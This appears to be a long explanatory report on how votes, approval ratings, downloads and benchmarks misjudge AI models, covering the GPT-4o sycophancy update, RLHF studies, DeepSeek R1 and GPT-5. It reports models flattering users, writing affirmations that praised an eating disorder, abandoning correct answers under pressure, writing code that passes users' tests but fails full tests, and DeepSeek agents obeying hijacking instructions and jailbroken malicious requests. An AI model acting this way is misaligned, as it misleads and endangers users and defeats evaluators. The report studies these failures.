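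According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), Arena says that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI in real use and that it is beginning to fill that role. But some of its customers are the developers it ranks, and it could lose their business by adopting rules they dislike, such as publishing every private score. It also has a strong reason to be fair, because its leaderboard would soon be worthless to buyers if people believed it was for sale. None of these reports gives evidence that payment has changed a model's rank. Outsiders could more easily judge whether it has if Arena published who pays, how many versions each company tests, and which votes it counts.

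### What users value and what merely sways them

Tuning a model to please people isn't necessarily cheating. If users want clear explanations, a version that explains things more clearly is more useful to them, even if it can't solve any new problems. Users may also want a friendly tone. If Meta had released the experimental version, its score would have accurately reflected how much voters liked the product.

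Tuning misleads people when it wins their votes through qualities they wouldn't want if they understood the effect. Confident wording can make a wrong answer more convincing, and praise can make a user's weak business plan seem good. A company that trains on votes alone can't easily tell these effects from real improvements, because both win votes. Later the same month, OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update that flattered its users.

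One way to separate votes for better answers from votes for a good impression is to ask people again after they have checked or used the answers. Suppose a tuned version wins 60 percent of blind votes against the original, but only 50 percent once voters know which facts were wrong and which code failed. The extra votes then came from an impression that voters revised after checking. If it still wins 60 percent, people probably value something about the answers themselves. A second vote would cost more and take longer than the first, and people might still favor an answer that praises them after learning that its advice was bad. The evaluator therefore also has to measure whether the advice worked.

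## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: training on users' approval

On April 24, 2025, less than three weeks after Meta launched Llama 4, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people so much that OpenAI started withdrawing it four days later. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with users, praises them or supports their plans even though an honest answer would not. Meta had tuned a model to please visitors to a voting site, while OpenAI had trained GPT-4o partly on ratings in which ordinary users said only whether they liked an answer.

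### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and complaints began right away. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes one user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it had potential. More worryingly, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, when a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT wrote them.

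According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed ChatGPT's hidden instructions late on Sunday to reduce the flattery, and on Monday began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI called the restored version "more balanced", but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was sycophantic too. That version, from late March, had improved at math, science and coding, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains by restoring an earlier one. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, acknowledged that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too flattering.

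### Good test results and a few uneasy testers

Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on fixed sets of tasks covering math, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare their reactions with those of other users. Those given the update liked it, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

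Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend long periods chatting with each new model, said this one felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company gave users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy in this version.

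The testers were right this time, but OpenAI didn't report how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers feel uneasy about 80 percent of bad updates and 30 percent of good ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has only a 23 percent chance of being bad (0.08/0.35), up from 10 percent. That would be a good reason to delay the update for a more specific test, but not to cancel it. Anthropic had already developed such a test for sycophancy in 2022.

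### How approval becomes a reward

In the last stage of training, GPT-4o wrote answers to prompts, and OpenAI's software scored them using several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users would like the answer. Training then made high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

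Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A thumbs-up adds the same reward whether the user liked the answer because it was correct or because it was flattering. Suppose users approve of 80 percent of correct answers and 50 percent of wrong ones. Making the model correct 10 percentage points more often would then raise approval by 3 points. If adding a compliment to every answer also raised approval by 3 points, training on approval alone would reward both changes equally, and the model would probably learn to give compliments much more easily.

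Other reward signals can counteract this, depending on their weights. OpenAI didn't publish its weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. If a user asks about a weak business plan, a candid answer might score 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for approval, while a flattering one might score 0.6 for quality and 0.9 for approval.

| Weight on approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
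| 20% | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 60% | 0.68 | 0.78 |

Training favors flattery over candor once the weight on users' approval exceeds 40 percent. Several small changes that each reduce the influence of quality could therefore be harmless separately but together make training favor flattery.

### What reward models get wrong about people

Preference tuning uses a reward model to predict people's preferences, and this model's errors also affect training. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested four reward models on five traits: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. For each trait, they used an AI model to produce pairs of answers that differed mainly in that trait. They then compared the reward models' choices on 100 pairs with the majority vote of three people.

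On jargon and vagueness, the reward models' scores conflicted with people's preferences more than half the time. The models tended to score the vaguer or more technical answer higher when people didn't prefer it. On list formatting, the scores conflicted with people's preferences only about 15 percent of the time.

The reward models favored the more flattering answer no more often than people did. But three general-purpose AI models acting as judges chose it about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people. A developer who replaces human raters with AI judges could therefore make a model more sycophantic.

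The human figure may not apply to ChatGPT's ratings. Participants in this study judged replies to opinions that the researchers had generated, so they were not being flattered themselves, as ChatGPT users are when they rate a flattering reply.

### An earlier experiment on convincing wrong answers

About seven months before the GPT-4o update, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether preference tuning makes wrong answers more convincing. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual technical name for preference tuning. The study used two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and one that wrote programs.

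The researchers tuned the question-answering model with either a reward model built for the task or one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model for programs that passed the two easiest tests, because the people in their pilot study had mostly used a few simple tests to check programs.

They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge whether answers were correct, with bonuses for being right. The readers had three minutes per answer and the students had ten. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers.

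| Task and reward | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but their mistakes became harder to spot. The tuned question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The tuned programming model wrote tangled code that passed the students' own tests but failed the full set of tests.

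These numbers need a strong caveat. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that the question-answering model had trained on severely shortened passages. In about 86 to 88 percent of cases, the shortened text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the passages, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text.

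Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the Chatbot Arena version with full passages, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and higher rewards no longer came with lower accuracy. They didn't repeat the human study or the other two versions, so they haven't shown that the effect on people would disappear. They accept that training on user feedback has misled people in real products. But the large increases in the table probably overstate the effect of ordinary preference tuning.

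The flawed setup still resembles the common situation in which people ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer. When they click thumbs-up, they too may be rewarding an argument they can't check.

### Whether people rate flattering models as better

Several newer experiments directly tested whether flattery improves people's opinion of a model. The largest set, Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), involved 2,405 people in the US. In one experiment, 800 of them discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

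People who talked to the approving version rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality and were 13 percent more likely to say they would use it again. They also trusted its capability and reliability 8 percent more, although both versions were the same model. The approving version made people more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologize or make amends.

The study had no neutral version, so part of the difference may reflect people's dislike of a chatbot that condemns them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose which to continue with. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6 percent, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. These people tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than those who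 chose another AI to say their choice had given the most useful advice.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared people's ratings with test results. They instructed GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly flattering or strongly flattering, and also tested it without such instructions. In one test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers and argued for a wrong one.

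| Instructions | Accuracy on neutral questions | Accuracy after repeated challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| None | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Mildly flattering | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Strongly flattering | 53.6% | 8.7% |

The two columns use different sets of questions, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. An ordinary benchmark would have shown almost no difference between the four versions, but someone who argued with the strongly flattering one would nearly always have ended up with a wrong answer.

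Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day workweek, with one of the four versions. People rated their trust in the objective version at an average of 3.73 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.26 for the version without instructions. They also found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. In a second study, 198 people used the model's feedback to revise emails, and the quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly between versions.

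A developer who chose between the versions by people's ratings would not have picked the one that best held on to correct answers. This doesn't prove that people prefer wrong answers, because the policy questions had no correct answers and the objective version may have seemed cold as well as less agreeable.

People don't always prefer more flattery. Neither flattering version in this experiment got significantly better ratings than the model without instructions. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), ratings rose as answers went from critical to mildly affirming, then fell when the flattery became obvious. If people in OpenAI's A/B tests mostly saw the update's milder compliments, this pattern could help explain why they liked it even though others soon mocked it.

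People can also fail to notice sycophancy when it harms their work. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), beginners debugging machine-learning code did poorly with a highly sycophantic model, and most didn't notice the sycophancy. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers. An unmodified GPT chatbot tended to offer examples that fit their existing guess, and only 5.9 percent of the people using it found the rule, compared with 29.5 percent of those who received random examples that fit the true rule.

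### Why more ratings would not have helped

OpenAI had far more evidence from users than from its testers, but each user could see only part of the problem. If ChatGPT praises someone's business plan, the plan may be good. The flattery becomes clear only when the model praises a terrible plan just as warmly. Someone rating one answer usually can't make that comparison, but a tester who chats with the model for hours can, and so can people who post its replies to absurd ideas online.

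A larger A/B test would have measured users' approval more precisely, but it would not have shown whether the model's praise was deserved. A better test gives the model good and bad plans and checks whether its answers differ. Another gives it the same work twice, once with a note that the user likes it, and checks whether its assessment changes.

The update behaved worse, but there is no good evidence that it was less capable. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was among the candidates with the best scores for intelligence and safety. So the testers had noticed a fault in how the model behaved toward people that did not show in its test scores or popularity.

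### What OpenAI changed, and how much models still flatter

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to testers' impressions. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behavior, even when A/B tests looked good. It planned to offer users an optional early trial and to announce even small updates publicly. In its first account, it had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using their feedback.

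GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025, was less validating, though some users missed the older model's warmth. By October, the head of ChatGPT was telling staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An accompanying memo set a goal to increase daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. OpenAI therefore still had a commercial reason to make its models agreeable.

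Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. They published this in March 2026 but ran the tests between March and August 2025, according to their 2025 preprint. The GPT-4o version they tested dated from November 2024, before the update that caused the outcry. In some conflicts, that version still sided with a person whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong.

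More recently, Naveed and Fain found that GPT-5.4-mini, without special instructions, agreed with users' stated views 72 to 80 percent of the time on three sets of questions, where a model unaffected by those views would average 50 percent. They also had the model give feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical work, with and without a note in the request that the user really liked the piece. When an AI judge rated one version of the feedback as more positive, it was the version given with the note 94.7 percent of the time. Instructions to be objective lowered this to 65.2 percent.

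These results show that a model released well after OpenAI's promises could still change its assessment of a poem because the user liked it. They come from one small model outside the ChatGPT app, and the AI judge was GPT-4o, so they don't measure how much ChatGPT flatters its users today.

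## DeepSeek R1: a sudden public impression and the policy response

On January 20, 2025, three months before OpenAI's flattering update, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had trained largely on whether its answers were correct. A week later, DeepSeek's app led the American download chart, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value in a single day. Download charts and share prices don't measure what a model can do, but many people took these events as evidence that China had caught up in AI.

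### From a quiet release to a market shock

DeepSeek had released an earlier model, V3, on December 26, 2024. Specialists noticed it, but most of the public did not. Its technical report put the cost of training at $5.6 million, the figure that later made headlines, based on about 2.79 million hours of chip time at a rental price of $2 an hour. The total left out earlier research and experiments. On January 27, Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek said it had spent $5.6 million developing its model.

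DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3's base model in reasoning. DeepSeek's app then overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the US. This happened on Monday, January 27, according to Michigan Public (2025), or over the preceding weekend, according to Fox Business' *China's DeepSeek derails Nasdaq, Nvidia, AI darlings*. Nvidia's shares fell almost 17 percent that Monday, their worst day since March 2020.

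By then R1 had been public for a week and the cost figure for a month. The main change was that far more people had heard of them.

### What users saw for the first time

R1 was free to use, and the app displayed the reasoning the model wrote before each answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how this reasoning developed in an experimental version called R1-Zero. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program rewarded those with the right result in the required format. Training then favored answers that scored above the average of the 16.

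Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 point, and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. DeepSeek didn't show R1-Zero how to reason, but the model's answers grew longer and it began to check its own steps. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

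R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance. DeepSeek also used preference tuning, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer use could teach the model to exploit flaws in the reward.

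The visible reasoning probably helped impress people, who could watch R1 try one approach, find a mistake and start again. They could also look through the reasoning for the error behind a wrong answer.

OpenAI had offered reasoning models since September 2024, but only to paying ChatGPT subscribers, who saw summaries of the reasoning. People who used both apps for free were therefore comparing R1 with GPT-4o. Epoch AI's combined index, calculated later, suggests how much this mattered.

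| Model | Access in mid-January 2025 | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | Free in ChatGPT, with limits | 129.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Free | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Free from January 20 | 139.9 |
| o1 | Paid ChatGPT plans | 142.8 |

Someone who found DeepSeek's free app more capable than free ChatGPT was probably right, but would have been wrong to conclude that DeepSeek had overtaken OpenAI. OpenAI's o1 scored slightly higher than R1, though their margins of error overlap. On January 31, OpenAI gave free users o3-mini, a newer reasoning model that scores 141.6, so R1's clear advantage over free ChatGPT lasted 11 days.

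### What a download chart measures

An app chart mostly reflects recent downloads, which favors a new app over one that people already have. Suppose 100 million people have installed ChatGPT and another 100,000 do so each day. A new app with 150,000 downloads a day will rank above it, even though ChatGPT has hundreds of times as many users.

Price also mattered. InvestmentNews' *Nvidia stock slumps 17% amid DeepSeek shock, but rival shows cracks* notes that DeepSeek was giving away what its rivals charged for. Sam Altman called R1 impressive, particularly for its price. Demand for the app, which was the most downloaded at the time, also contributed to an outage of more than an hour.

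Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, a later Chinese model, shows that a more capable model can get far fewer downloads. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, evaluated it in November 2025. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model beat R1 on all eight benchmarks. Yet in its first month, people downloaded it from Hugging Face, a site for sharing open models, only a tenth as often as they had downloaded R1 in its first month. These were downloads of the models themselves rather than of phone apps, but they too seem to have depended heavily on how much attention each model received.

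### What a share price measures

Nvidia's share price reflects what investors expect the company to earn, so they had reason to worry about R1 even if it was no better than o1. A cheaper way to build an equally good model might reduce demand for chips. Losses were concentrated in AI companies, while the Dow Jones Industrial Average rose 0.7 percent and most US stocks gained, according to the Milwaukee Independent.

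Cheaper AI doesn't necessarily reduce chip sales. If each task needs half as much computing, sales fall only if people do fewer than twice as many tasks. Nvidia pointed out that running such models takes large numbers of its chips. Its shares passed their earlier peak by the summer of 2025, which suggests that investors had overestimated the threat, although many other things also affected the price.

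The fall in Nvidia's value was evidence about investors' beliefs, mainly about cost. It can't show whether R1 was better or worse than o1.

### How R1 compared with o1

DeepSeek reported similar scores for R1 and o1. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME 2024, against 79.2 for o1, and 49.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified, against 48.9. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, o1 led by 75.7 to 71.5. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, so the two models may not have been tested under the same conditions.

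CAISI's later tests of R1 agreed with DeepSeek's on science but not on programming. R1 scored 72.6 percent on GPQA, close to what DeepSeek reported, but only 25.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, about half of what DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek had led the model through a fixed series of repair steps, while CAISI ran it as an agent that chose its own steps. CAISI's scores on this benchmark also tend to be lower than other evaluators', partly because CAISI limits how much text a model can process. R1 could often repair a program when given enough structure, but it performed poorly when working independently.

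Few people who tried the chatbot would have discovered this. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but the low agent score helps explain why they see such a difference between R1 and the open models of 2026.

Estimates of how far R1 trailed the leading closed models also depend on the index. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts it 130 days behind at release, which corresponds to September 12, 2024, the day OpenAI released o1-preview. On Epoch AI's index, R1 scores higher than o1-preview, and the first model to match R1 is the full o1, which OpenAI released 46 days before R1.

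### How governments responded

Officials began responding the day Nvidia's shares fell. They cited rivalry with China, cost, and data security more than R1's measured capability.

| Date in 2025 | Response | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| January 27 | President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for US industry | Rivalry and cost |
| January 29 | Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to cut AI ties with China | Rivalry |
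| January 30 | Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data | Data protection |
| January 31 | Texas banned the app from state government devices | Data security |
| February 4 | Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices | National security |
| Early February | Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood proposed a ban on federal devices | Data security |

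Trump also welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI, saying that American companies could spend less for the same result. The device bans didn't depend on R1 being especially capable, since a mediocre chatbot that sent officials' questions to servers in China would raise the same concern. The timing alone doesn't show that the public's impression of R1 caused any of these measures.

Some critics focused on how the model behaved. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* cites a Cisco test in which DeepSeek blocked none of the harmful prompts, while GPT-4o blocked 86 percent and Google's Gemini 64 percent. This result is a reason to add safeguards before using R1 in a product, but the test did not measure how well R1 solves problems.

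Capability mattered more in the dispute over chip exports. The US had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) describes R1 as competitive with OpenAI's models despite those restrictions. Critics concluded that the policy had failed. But R1 was a poor test of the stricter rules that followed, because DeepSeek had trained V3 on the H800, which Nvidia designed to comply with the first rules and could legally sell to China until October 2023.

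Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a January 2025 essay that DeepSeek's savings roughly fitted an existing trend of falling costs. He thought export controls still mattered because companies would spend any savings on training more capable models, which would require even more chips. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so it had an interest in the outcome. His argument is still reasonable, because a company that uses chips more efficiently can also do more with additional chips.

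In April 2025, the US began requiring a license to sell China the H20, another chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules. According to Nvidia, the government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

### The CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. NIST published CAISI's first results on September 30 in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI compared R1, an updated R1 and the newer V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The table gives some of the scores in percent.

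| Benchmark | What it tests | R1 | V3.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.8 |
| GPQA | Hard science questions | 72.6 | 79.3 | 86.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 58.3 | 77.6 | 91.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 25.4 | 54.8 | 63.0 |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity | 16.7 | 40.0 | 73.5 |

A person asking R1 and GPT-5 ordinary factual questions might have noticed little difference, while a programmer or security researcher would have found GPT-5 far better. But OpenAI released GPT-5 more than six months after R1, so these results don't show that people misjudged R1 in January.

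According to NIST's summary, the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks" than V3.1 in software engineering and cybersecurity. On SWE-bench Verified, the top scorer, Claude Opus 4, solved 66.7 percent of tasks and V3.1 solved 54.8 percent. Opus 4 therefore solved 22 percent more tasks, but the gap was only 12 percentage points.

CAISI also challenged DeepSeek's reputation for low cost. It found that an American model cost 35 percent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies that model as GPT-5 mini. A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low price per task, because models differ in how many tokens they use.

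The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tested whether agents would follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model followed them 12 times as often as agents built on leading American models. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, the same model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

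Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Eric Hartford, who develops open models, objects that the evaluation confused using DeepSeek's own app with running a downloaded copy of the model. The app sends prompts to China, but a copy running on the user's own computer sends nothing to DeepSeek.

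Hartford is right that a count of downloads doesn't measure how much data reaches China. But *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the downloaded models itself instead of using DeepSeek's service. CAISI's findings on hijacking and malicious requests therefore apply to people who run the models privately, unless they add safeguards. Lutnick's general warning about foreign AI goes well beyond what a test of three models from one company can support.

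CAISI has since published a result that favors DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, found that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI placed V4 Pro's capability about eight months behind that of the leading American models, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that weren't public, so its estimate deserves more trust than DeepSeek's.

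On CAISI's scale, every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

### How far open models trail in late 2026

Raschka estimates, using a general index from Artificial Analysis, that the best open-weight (downloadable) model was about three months behind the best public closed models in December 2026. On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest open-weight score, 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

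The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it will keep growing daily until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures exclude any lead that companies have with unreleased models. On Epoch AI's general index, the average lag since January 2026 was four months.

Open-weight models were further behind in cybersecurity. In October, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra led with 171. Some models' scores come from only a few tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated a lag of four to seven months for the earlier GLM-5.2, down from six to ten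 months for previous open-weight models.

A model that lags by only a few months can still perform much worse. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release on Raschka's measure, but in a British and American government test of cyberattack skills that July, it scored 32.2 percent while top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

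## GPT-5: a launch judged a disappointment

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, as ChatGPT's new default model. Within a week, according to Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*, the general view was that the model was underwhelming and AI was approaching its limits. Yet on long programming tasks, GPT-5 scored almost exactly on the trend set by earlier models.

### Two years of anticipation

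GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* describes how expectations for its successor grew over the next two years. In February 2025, Sam Altman offered GPT-4.5 as a stopgap. In April, he delayed GPT-5 again and released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. For the launch, Altman promised OpenAI's "smartest, fastest, most useful model yet", VentureBeat reports. OpenAI called GPT-5 a "significant step along the path to AGI", or artificial general intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI thought it hit a home run with GPT-5*.

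The name may have contributed as much to the disappointment as the promises did. Transformer argues that OpenAI had taught people to expect each new GPT number to mean a much larger model, trained with far more computing power. GPT-5 was a refinement, similar in size to its predecessor. If OpenAI had called o3 "GPT-5", people might have been less disappointed in August.

### The first week

In ChatGPT, "GPT-5" was more than one model. A program called a router sent each question to either a fast chat model or a slower reasoning model. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) describes the anger this caused. The router also broke on launch day. Altman said the next day that it had been down for several hours, which had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

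Meanwhile, people were sharing screenshots of GPT-5's mistakes. Such screenshots spread easily when the question looks simple. ACS, Australia's professional association for computing, reports that the mistakes included the kinds of spelling and mathematics errors that earlier models had made. Users couldn't reliably tell which model had answered them, so a mistake in a screenshot from that day might have been caused by a weakness in the reasoning model or the chat model, or by the broken router.

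OpenAI also gave people a reason to distrust its test results. A bar chart at the launch showed lower scores on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark, with much taller bars than higher scores. Notebookcheck reports that Altman called it a "mega chart screwup" and that OpenAI published corrected figures.

The loudest complaint was that OpenAI had removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on the day GPT-5 launched. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) found that losing GPT-4o was the biggest grievance in a Reddit discussion with OpenAI's staff. A day after the launch, Altman promised to let Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month, keep using GPT-4o. By August 13, users could also choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, according to *ChatGPT users revolt over GPT-5 release* (Tom's Hardware). Altman later admitted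 that OpenAI had handled the launch badly, according to *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025).

### Missing GPT-4o without thinking it more capable

Many people who wanted GPT-4o back described GPT-5 as cold or robotic, and some had relied on the older model for company. They weren't claiming that GPT-4o could do more. One Reddit user quoted by VentureBeat accepted that GPT-5 was much better for research and coding but preferred GPT-4o for developing stories and characters. Some people were similarly attached to Anthropic's models. Five days before the GPT-5 launch, about 200 people in San Francisco held a funeral for the company's retired Claude 3 models, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

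The users were right that the tone had changed. After an update in April proved too flattering, OpenAI deliberately made GPT-5 less sycophantic and less effusive, with fewer emoji. VentureBeat reports that the share of sycophantic responses fell from 14.5 percent to under 6 percent.

Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations, tested whether people would still prefer GPT-4o to GPT-5 if they didn't know which model they were using. It paid 490 people to compare the models in 850 conversations. The evaluators wrote prompts on subjects such as personal problems and casual chat, then judged two unlabeled answers. They preferred GPT-4o 48 percent of the time and GPT-5 43 percent, with 9 percent ties. They noted sycophancy problems in 9 percent of GPT-4o's answers and 2 percent of GPT-5's.

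Surge AI overstates this result by calling it a clear preference for GPT-4o. The percentages correspond to about 408 wins for GPT-4o and 366 for GPT-5. If people had no preference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in eight. The test also left out science, mathematics and advanced reasoning, and it used GPT-5's chat model, so it is weak evidence about capability.

An anonymous developer's public website gave a different result. Visitors chose between unlabeled answers from GPT-4o and the chat version of GPT-5, and VentureBeat reports that a slight majority of those who posted their results had preferred GPT-5. Those visitors aren't a representative sample. The developer had also told both models to write short answers without formatting, which would have hidden some of the style differences users were complaining about. Together, the two tests suggest that people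 were fairly evenly divided when they couldn't see the models' names.

### Blind votes that put the reasoning model near the bottom

A later comparison, Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown*, ranked the chat and reasoning versions of GPT-5 separately, using votes that people cast during ordinary conversations. The table gives their style-adjusted ranks among 22 entries. The "effort" setting controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

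| Version of GPT-5 | Rank in users' votes |
|---|---|
| Chat model, no reasoning | Joint 1st |
| Reasoning model, low effort | 14th |
| Reasoning model, medium effort | 19th |
| Reasoning model, high effort | 21st |

Other benchmarks suggest the opposite order for the three effort settings, with high effort best. Scale AI checked whether the prompts' subject matter explained the result, but found no convincing improvement on programming prompts. It then asked people to write prompts specifically to test the models. GPT-5 won only 25 percent of 79 decided comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model built for speed.

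OpenAI had designed this version of GPT-5 mainly for programming and for agents, so judging it in a chat window put it at a disadvantage. But these voters were not involved in the botched launch and couldn't see the model's name. Guessing from their preferences which version was the most capable would have given nearly the opposite of the right answer.

### How METR measured GPT-5

METR measures a model's capability mainly by its time horizon, the length of task that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it, not the time the model needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times paid professionals on most of them. Each model then tries every task six times. METR fits a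 curve that predicts the chance of success from a task's length, and the horizon is the length at which that chance is 50 percent.

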